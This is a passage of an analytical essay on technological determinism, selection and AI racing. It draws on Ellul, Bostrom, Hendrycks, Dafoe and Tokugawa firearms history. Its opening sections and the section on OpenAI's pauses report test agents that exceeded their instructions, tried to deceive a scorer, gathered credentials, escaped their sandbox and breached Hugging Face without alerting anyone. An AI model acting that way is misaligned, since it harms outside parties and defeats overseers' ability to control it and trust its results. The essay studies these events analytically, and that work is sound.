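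The two explanations are also compatible. Access and credentials help with many kinds of task, so training that rewards success on thousands of different tasks will tend to strengthen the habit of looking for them. A model could acquire the habit without working out that access is useful in general. The convergence would then come from what training rewards, and Turner's doubts about optimal policies would not apply to it. Developers could also try to correct the habit, since they decide what to reward. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping.

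The way OpenAI ran the test made all of this more likely. The test included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents had no approved way to give up on one. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs of its models breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. In early July, the volume of agent activity brought down the system the agents were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it, wiping the messages, and restarted the tests.

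To measure how much its safeguards would have mattered, OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. It found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the tendency depends on circumstances and does not follow from intelligence alone. Such a reduction might still not have prevented the breach, because a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers.

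Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the lack of it does not explain why agents tried to get out. Many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to. A few refused to take part in the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. Omohundro warned about this kind of indifference, using the example of a chess robot that bears nobody any ill will.

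### Winner's list beside Bostrom's

Winner described five ways in which large systems secure themselves, as NASA did by searching for missions. These ways resemble Bostrom's subgoals, but Winner wrote 35 years earlier and was thinking of companies and government agencies.

| Winner's systems | Nearest item on Bostrom's list | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control suppliers and markets | Resource acquisition | Gathered credentials and outside computing resources |
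| Influence the politics that regulates them | None, though it would serve self-preservation | Tried to deceive the scorer |
| Find a new mission to match their capabilities | Goal-content integrity, which is nearly the opposite | Took up goals from one another |
| Create the needs they serve | None | No evidence |
| Find a crisis that justifies expansion | None, though it would bring in resources | No evidence |
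| Not on the list, since all five methods serve it | Self-preservation | Some gave up their own runs |
| Not on the list | Cognitive enhancement | Pooled what they learned |
| Not on the list | Technological perfection | Built and shared tools |

The lists agree most closely on resources. Influencing a regulator is also fairly similar to the agents' work on the scorer, since both are attempts to control the judge. Omohundro expected a system to protect the measure of its success from corruption, but these agents tried to corrupt it, most likely because they were trying to get a pass mark rather than the skill it was supposed to measure.

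The lists differ on whether a system keeps its goals. In Winner's account, a system will change its mission to survive. NASA's leaders, for example, gave up Moon landings to preserve their organization. Bostrom's agent survives in order to carry out its original mission. If someone offered to keep them running on condition that they did something else, Winner's organization would accept, while Bostrom's agent would refuse if it could, or pretend to accept.

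The agents at OpenAI were closer to Winner's organization in this respect, at least as a group. Individual agents were expendable. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. The group's work moved from solving tasks to deceiving the scorer and then to gaining access to Hugging Face, and one agent remarked that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This shift took about three days, compared with several years at NASA. It looks like reverse adaptation, since what the agents could do increasingly determined what they tried to do.

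But Winner derives his list from the way organizations depend on suppliers, customers and governments. His argument requires people with ordinary motives in each position, and doesn't require the organization as a whole to have a goal. Bostrom's argument requires only one agent that has a goal and works out what would serve it. A developer who accepts Bostrom's account will try to give each agent better goals. On Winner's account this may not be enough, because well-meaning members can still form a system that acts to maintain itself. The argument for gradual disempowerment develops this possibility for whole societies.

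### Technique without a goal

Ellul goes further than Winner and denies that technique has any goal, even survival. In *The Technological System* he writes that technique does not advance towards anything and moves only because it is pushed from behind. Technicians combine what already exists, and this makes the next step possible. Ellul regards the purposes people announce for their work, such as happiness or progress, mostly as justifications added afterwards. If he is right, any resemblance between technique's growth and an agent's behaviour is superficial.

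Technological perfection is the item on Bostrom's list that Ellul would find most familiar, but he would reject Bostrom's explanation of it. Bostrom explains an action by the result that the agent expects from it, so for him agents look for efficient methods because they have goals to accomplish. Ellul explains a development by what came before it, and he thinks the search for efficiency continues whether or not anyone has a goal to accomplish.

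Some of what happened in July is close to Ellul's law of use, which holds that having a means is reason enough to use it. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that no other agent had told it to hold off, and concluded that it was free to see what the credentials gave access to.

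The agents' goals still made a great difference. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that its models had never solved, although these made up only 22 per cent of the test. If agents had used the board simply because it was available, those with solvable tasks should have used it about as often. Part of the gap may arise because an agent that solves its task finishes early and has less time to find the board. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with agents looking for other means when the permitted ones failed.

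Ellul's account explains the company's behavior better than the agents' behavior. OpenAI had made models that might be good at attacking software, so it had to test how good they were and find out which safeguards they required. The test led to a break-in, and OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, more automated monitoring and new kinds of training. Each step created a technical problem for the next one to solve, as in Ellul's example of the polluted rivers. No agent had to want this sequence, and it would have gone much the same way if the agents had broken out for some other reason.

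## Firearms in Japan, 1543 to 1868: selection by military and economic competition

Ellul says that technique moves only because it is pushed from behind, but he is vague about what pushes it. Selection could be what pushes it. If states with better weapons conquer their neighbours, or frighten them into copying, better weapons will spread whether or not anybody thinks they improve the world. Japan is the usual counterexample because, according to a well-known account, it gave up guns for more than two centuries and came to no harm.

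Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan's feudal lords had long been at war with one another, and smiths soon began copying the weapon. At Nagashino in 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga's gunners fired from behind wooden fences and broke the Takeda clan's cavalry. Kirkus Reviews (1979) mentions a Japanese waterproof cover that let a matchlock fire in the rain, and calls Japanese weapons of the time arguably better than European ones. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, Oda's successor, unified the country and sent an army with guns into Korea. The Tokugawa family took power after his death and ruled as shoguns from 1603.

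Most English-speaking readers know what happened next from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argues that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword until American warships arrived in 1853. He thought this proved that people can reverse a technology and that an economy without growth can support a civilized life. The historian Watt, in *A Giant Step Back* (1979), enjoyed the story but did not see how it proved the claim about growth.

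### Whether the Japanese gave up guns

Japanese historians have disputed Perrin's story since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their evidence. The first article of Toyotomi's 1588 sword-hunting ordinance ordered villagers to surrender firearms, but the second mentions only swords and short swords. Officials made little effort to collect guns. They mainly wanted to stop villagers from wearing swords, which marked out the warrior class.

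Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase of a third during years when Perrin says the country was turning away from guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 firearms and the warriors had 200. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, a lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his area. His successor returned them in 1639.

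Villagers used these guns on boar, deer and monkeys, and very rarely on people. An ordinance of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in a village that used firearms, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, so villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Enomoto adds that the lords kept to this mainly because they feared losing their legitimacy, not because they thought guns dishonourable.

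Perrin's account is better supported on armies. The shogunate restricted the making of guns, and after 1638 it fought no major war that might have given it a reason to improve them. By the end of the seventeenth century Japan had fallen behind Europe in using gunpowder, and most Japanese guns were still matchlocks when Commodore Matthew Perry's squadron arrived in July 1853. The domains then hurried to improve their firearms, and they bought foreign ones once Japan had opened ports to foreign trade. British ships bombarded the capital of the Satsuma domain in 1863, and a Western fleet attacked the Chōshū domain a year later. Both domains acquired modern rifles and led the forces that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

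Guns therefore survived wherever they still gave their owners an advantage. Farmers kept shooting the boar that ate their crops, but no lord was likely to gain or lose a province because of the quality of his muskets. According to Kirkus Reviews, Europeans had disliked guns too, but their backlash came to nothing. A European king who gave up guns would still have had armed neighbours.

Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, treats Europe and Japan as a virtual experiment on whether gunpowder caused the military changes of the sixteenth century, since both regions had it. The comparison is also useful for the period after 1600, when European armies kept improving the gun and Japanese armies did not. The gun itself cannot explain this difference, but the presence of rivals in Europe and their absence in Japan can. Distance helped keep foreign rivals away from Japan. Toyotomi and the Tokugawa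 removed domestic rivals by conquest and then by settling the boundary disputes that lords had previously fought over.

### Dafoe's family of claims

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, developed a general version of this explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's views, but Dafoe uses it for a family of claims that emphasize technology's tendency to develop autonomously, its tendency to shape society, or both.

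Ellul claims both tendencies, but people can accept either without the other. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is about which capabilities people will eventually obtain, not what those capabilities will do to society. Winner's story of the Skolt herders is about the effects of snowmobiles, and would be just as true if their invention had been an accident.

Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending above all on the scale of analysis. The critics, usually called constructivists, explain technologies by the choices and quarrels of the people who make and use them. This works well for an Edo village, such as the one that refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish. But a historian who compares all the major states between 1500 and 1900 will find them converging on rifles and artillery, which local decisions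 like this one don't explain. Even at a large scale, the convergence may be looser than determinists expect. criticalmaas argues from premodern cases that technical development has more viable branches than people tend to assume.

An appeal to scale can become an excuse, like Ellul's allowance for delays of any length. Dafoe's proposed mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, reduces that danger. On this thesis, military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organization can last. The length of a delay then depends on whether a society has rivals able to hurt it, which historians can observe. The thesis would be hard to defend if the shogunate had modernized its army in 1750 with no enemy threatening it, or if Japan had ignored Perry and the ships that followed him and kept its independence with matchlocks.

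The thesis covers social organization as well as weapons, and in Japan both changed. After 1868 the new government abolished the domains and conscripted commoners. In 1876 it limited the open carrying of swords to soldiers, police and other authorized people on duty, so the old warrior class could no longer wear them as a mark of rank. Dafoe later returned to the internal structure of states in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), written with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel.

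Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism as a special case of what he calls sociotechnical selectionism, which can also include constructivist theories. In those theories, selection would presumably depend on fashion, law or users' tastes. Selectionism in this broad sense is compatible with almost any outcome. Military-economic adaptationism is more informative because it holds that selection depends mostly on military and economic competition.

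### The conditions and the arithmetic

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Sixteenth-century Japan met all three. Lords differed in how many gunners they had, armies kept and copied methods that worked, and successful lords took land from the others. Under the Tokugawa, domains still differed in their weapons and still passed on the skill of making them. But the third condition no longer held, because a better-armed domain could not take land from its neighbours.

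The larger a variant's advantage, the faster it spreads. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has adopted some technology, and adopters grow 10 per cent a year faster than others. The ratio of adopters to others starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each year. Adopters reach half the population when the ratio has risen 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years. With an advantage of 50 per cent, it takes about 11 years.

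| Adopters' yearly advantage | Years to reach 10 per cent | Years to reach half | Years to reach 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 241 | 462 | 924 |
| 10 per cent | 25 | 48 | 96 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | 11 | 23 |

With a 1 per cent advantage, adopters would not have reached half the population during the whole of Tokugawa rule. When selection is this weak, politics can have a large effect on the outcome. Selection is also slower when the advantage applies only some of the time. If a weapon gives the 10 per cent advantage only in wartime, and war comes one year in five, adopters need about 241 years to reach half the population instead of 48, and they never reach it if peace lasts.

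With a 10 per cent advantage, adopters make up less than a tenth of the population for more than half of the 48 years, so the majority can be slow to notice what is happening. People who want to hold a technology back have time to act during those years, but they may see little reason to.

In the model, variants spread only by growing, but Japan rearmed faster than that. Lords saw what foreign guns could do and bought some. When people can foresee who will win, they copy the winner before they lose, so the fear of losing starts to cause the changes that defeat would have caused. Deliberate racing between firms is the extreme case of this.

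### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI. AI agents will vary because companies, armies and individual users want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse successful designs, data and training methods, even when they train a system from scratch. People adopt and imitate some systems more than others. His examples outside AI include the web browser. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and required it for some websites, but people abandoned it anyway, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

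Hendrycks imagines two AI agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is more profitable, as it occasionally will be. Its owner will tend to do better, and others will copy the instructions. Firms that have people check an AI's decisions will also lose ground to firms that stop checking. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

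Selection differs from instrumental convergence because no agent has to work out that survival would serve its goals. Systems that happen to be hard to replace will be the ones still running. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers selection a much better argument than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things, while instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

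The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is the word "selfish". He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads the system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, though it knows nothing about genes. By this definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret.

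A pocket calculator that put a clerk out of work would also meet the definition. Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, but the definition implies nothing about motives. An agent might spread because it cooperates well. To reach his conclusion, he has to show that the agents that spread most will do so by circumventing people rather than pleasing them. Whether they do depends on who is selecting.

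### Breeders and their rivals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that people are domesticating AI. They argue that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. Breeders selected poodles for traits they liked, whereas wolves had to survive in the wild. Developers, regulators and customers mostly want AI to be obedient and helpful, so those traits should spread.

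In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

Two programs illustrate the difference between selection by competition and selection by people. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them, and over many generations parasites and deception have evolved among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose those problems, so people are still the breeders. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are edging closer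 to an ecosystem.

They also doubt that domestication is a safe model. They argue that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur and milk, which had no bearing on whether people could control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait people rely on to stay in control. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess computers for strength have not made them any harder to control. This is true, but a chess computer can only choose chess moves, so there was little room for it to become harder to control.

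Another objection is that AI has many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and later users may select for engagement or for evading filters, whatever the developer wanted. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still deliberate breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals in different directions, and the same variety among AI breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dominant and selfish type. If criminals breed an AI for crime, the harm comes from their purposes and not from blind evolution.

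That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't show that the breeders are free from competitive pressure. Military-economic adaptationism applies to them as well as to what they breed. The lords of the 1560s chose guns deliberately. A lord who preferred swords could have chosen them, but he would have risked losing his land. In the same way, a company can select its models for docility and expect to prosper as long as docile models win customers. Boudry cites an argument that this is happening, since pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If the more obedient model were also slower or more expensive, its developer would have to choose between obedience and market share.

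Regulators could change this by setting criteria for every competitor at once. A rule that binds all of them removes most of the advantage of ignoring it, much as the shogunate's ban on private war removed the advantage of a stronger army. Hendrycks writes that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and with it natural selection. Japan's lords answered to a single government that was willing to destroy whole villages, whereas AI companies answer to several rival governments.

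Selection against bad behaviour also works only if somebody detects the behaviour. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that appear to deceive people, so deception should reduce a model's chances of spreading. OpenAI did lock away the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. But Hendrycks observes that a product can be adopted merely because it appears useful. Müller and his co-authors similarly argue that control, like antibiotics, selects for whatever can evade it unless it is completely effective.

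Boudry thinks AI systems that reproduce in the wild will probably exist at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him in July with *Reply to Boudry*, which appeals to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. To apply the principle, a regulator has to know when breeding has turned into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to use until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

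### How AI systems inherit

Another objection to Hendrycks is that AI systems do not inherit traits as organisms do. Animals pass on genes, and selection depends on useful mutations arising. AI systems can pass on what they have learned, and developers can add a trait by design or train it away. Hendrycks replies that selection does not require reproduction or exact copying. The Price equation, which describes how a trait's frequency changes over time, requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

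Resemblance is enough for selection to occur, but the degree of resemblance affects which traits can spread. If one in ten of the adopters with a 10 per cent advantage loses the trait each year because a developer retrains or replaces the system, their numbers change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, relative to the others. They decline slightly, and the trait never spreads. With a 50 per cent advantage, the factor is 1.35, and the trait spreads despite the losses. Developers who keep removing an unwanted trait can therefore stop it from spreading when selection for it is weak, but not when selection is strong.

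Inheritance of learned traits can also make evolution faster. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the inheritance of acquired improvements separately to find out how it changes the speed of adaptation under natural selection. A companion paper by two of the same researchers examines when selection in mixed populations of people and AI would favour AI behaviour that benefits people, and whether such behaviour would last. They treat this as an open question, whereas Hendrycks expects selfishness to prevail.

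Within about fifteen years of Perry's arrival, the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū imported two centuries of their competitors' improvements in firearms, which an isolated animal species could not do with its competitors' adaptations. A society that falls behind can recover if it can copy its rivals before they conquer it. A period of restraint is therefore less dangerous than the comparison with biology suggests, provided that no rival gains a lead large enough to prevent copying.

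### Kaczynski's self-propagating systems

Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, read Ellul closely. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) he bases his case against technology on selection among "self-propagating systems", such as nations, companies and movements, which tend to promote their own survival and growth. He argues that selection in the short term favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences. Modern transport and communication allow a few of them to operate worldwide, and he expects their competition to destroy the biosphere unless the technological system collapses first.

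The argument gives a cause for technique's growth, but its conclusion is much too strong. Selection requires competitors. If power does concentrate in a few global systems, one of them might win and then restrain the rest, as the Tokugawa did. Kaczynski could answer that the Tokugawa peace ended when an outside competitor arrived. But a system that covered the world would have no outside competitors, so only rivals within it could end its control. He gives no good reason to think they always could.

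### What selection adds to Ellul

Ellul knew that rivals force techniques on one another, but he treated competition as one of several supports for a process he thought universal. If competition is instead the main cause, people should be able to refuse a technique fairly safely when rivals are few or distant, when all of them accept the same rule, or when the technique gives little advantage. The American decision to abandon a supersonic airliner is an example of the last condition. Britain and France persisted with Concorde and gained nothing that would have pressured the United States to follow.

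Selection only sorts techniques that already exist, so explaining where new ones come from still requires something like Ellul's account of how techniques combine. Selection also has difficulty explaining techniques that grow where competition is weak. Ellul counts organization and administration as technique, and Tokugawa Japan had a great deal of both in peacetime. Domains kept detailed registers of firearms and updated them when a villager replaced a broken gun. Villages sealed guns that were no longer in use, and central officials regulated who could wear which sword. This administration grew while Japanese armies let their guns fall behind and no foreign rival was pressing the shogunate to build it.

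## Anthropic's pause pledge and the pauses of 2026: racing between AI companies

The Tokugawa shoguns could stop Japan's lords from competing because they ruled all of them, but nobody rules all the companies that build advanced AI, and their executives watch one another closely. Selection can happen without foresight, because a careless company can outgrow a careful one. In a race, the careful company expects this and becomes less careful in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough, explaining that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their work later that year.

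### How a race uses up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

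A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5, meaning that a team values a rival's success half as much as its own. If the leader kept a safety of 0.6, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.4. Its AI would then have almost a 40 per cent chance of working, so winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3, half of the 0.6 chance that the leader's AI would work. The second team would therefore cut its safety, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

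The teams stop cutting safety when the leader reaches 0.4. To win, the second team would then have to go below 0.2, and winning would be worth slightly less to it than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader finishes first with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
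|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Two teams that are exactly level give up all their safety, even though this makes disaster certain.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the top two teams tends to shrink. More information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Their formulas give the following results if enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

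| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close, so cutting safety would certainly add risk but might not help it win. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a clear reason to cut safety. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. In that case, adding teams makes the race safer if capabilities vary widely enough, because a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than a few.

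These figures are averages over many possible races, but information can help in a single race, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing. The Americans raced for years against a German bomb programme that never became a serious effort, and better intelligence would have given them a reason to slow down.

### Whether AI companies have these payoffs

The model's results follow from its assumed payoffs, and they are not evidence that AI companies have those payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team dislikes every other team equally, that only the first AI matters, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. They mention several possible refinements but keep the simple version. If companies cared little about who won, all but the closest races would be safe under the same formula.

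Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safety can also help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits and customers prefer them. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

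His argument changes the result. Suppose better recruits and more trusting customers let a team recover half of the speed it loses to safety. In the example above, the second team would then have to give up twice as much safety to catch the leader, so the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Amodei still considers the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

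Ellul thought that rivals force techniques on one another, which is consistent with the model's results for close races. The two accounts differ when one company has a long lead. In the model, that company can take full precautions without losing the race, but under Ellul's law of use it has no reason to wait.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, in the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, which is some evidence for a race to the top.

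The pledge always had exceptions, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. At first the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

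The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the pledge. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

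Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge because it foresaw a race it might lose, so this is a case of racing, not selection.

An appendix to the policy comes close to the model's formula. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable AI model, it will delay development until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July.

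Ellul would have expected a company with strong rivals to drop a moral restraint, but he gives no reason why the restraint should return when the company is far ahead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This matches how a leader behaves in the racing model, although the evidence is Amodei's own account, written a few weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

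Competition was also only part of the reason Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Even a company with no rivals would have had trouble promising to pause at a threshold it couldn't measure. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might need were also beyond any single company. The announcement cites a RAND report that calls the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

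Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a pause. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break.

### Employees ask the government for help

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories, who numbered 1,324 according to Willison, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, so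 the signatories weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. The race model is less bleak, because a team with a long enough lead does best by being careful. In either model, people who dislike the likely outcome of the competition have good reason to ask an outsider to change the rules.

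The statement fits poorly with Ellul's picture of people as recording devices. The signers were building the technique, objected to its speed, and could explain why they did not slow down. Ellul could point out that they wanted more tools, some technical and some administrative, and that he counts both as technique. He could add that signing did not require anyone to stop work.

### OpenAI's pauses

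OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and shifted resources to safety. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

The Turkish site Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links the September pause to further security failures. In one, an agent in a training task got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Another involved unauthorized access to government websites. In early December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

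According to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that the pause weakened its competitive position and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. The simple race model cannot easily explain such a pause, because it predicts that two level teams will take no safety precautions at all. Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier together, so OpenAI had no obvious lead.

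One reason for the difference is that, in the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. That may be true of a disaster that kills everybody. But a break-in by OpenAI's agents harms OpenAI far more than Google, so OpenAI has a selfish incentive to prevent the next one even in a close race. This incentive is strongest for accidents that a company survives and has to answer for, and it gives less protection against the catastrophes that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

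The pauses also left most of the business running. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that people used OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, so heavily in September that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company short of computing power may lose less by training fewer models for a while.

Ellul could compare these pauses to stopping a machine to repair it. The pauses followed faults, and OpenAI used the time to work on safety and security without suggesting that it might decide against building the next model. The comparison fits the events well, but it would fit almost any temporary pause. The race model is easier to test because it implies that a company level with its rivals would not have paused, but OpenAI did pause.

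### A proposal to slow down, and two governments' answers

In September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He came to favor slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

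His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and have much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In the model, this is the easiest step for a company to take alone, because admitting evaluators doesn't slow its training. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. He had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

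Evaluators could make an agreement possible, because without them no company could tell whether the others were keeping to it. But evaluators also learn how capable each company's models are. If that information reached competitors, the companies would come closer to all knowing each other's capabilities, and in the race model, that is riskier than ignorance. Companies already guard such information for commercial reasons. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

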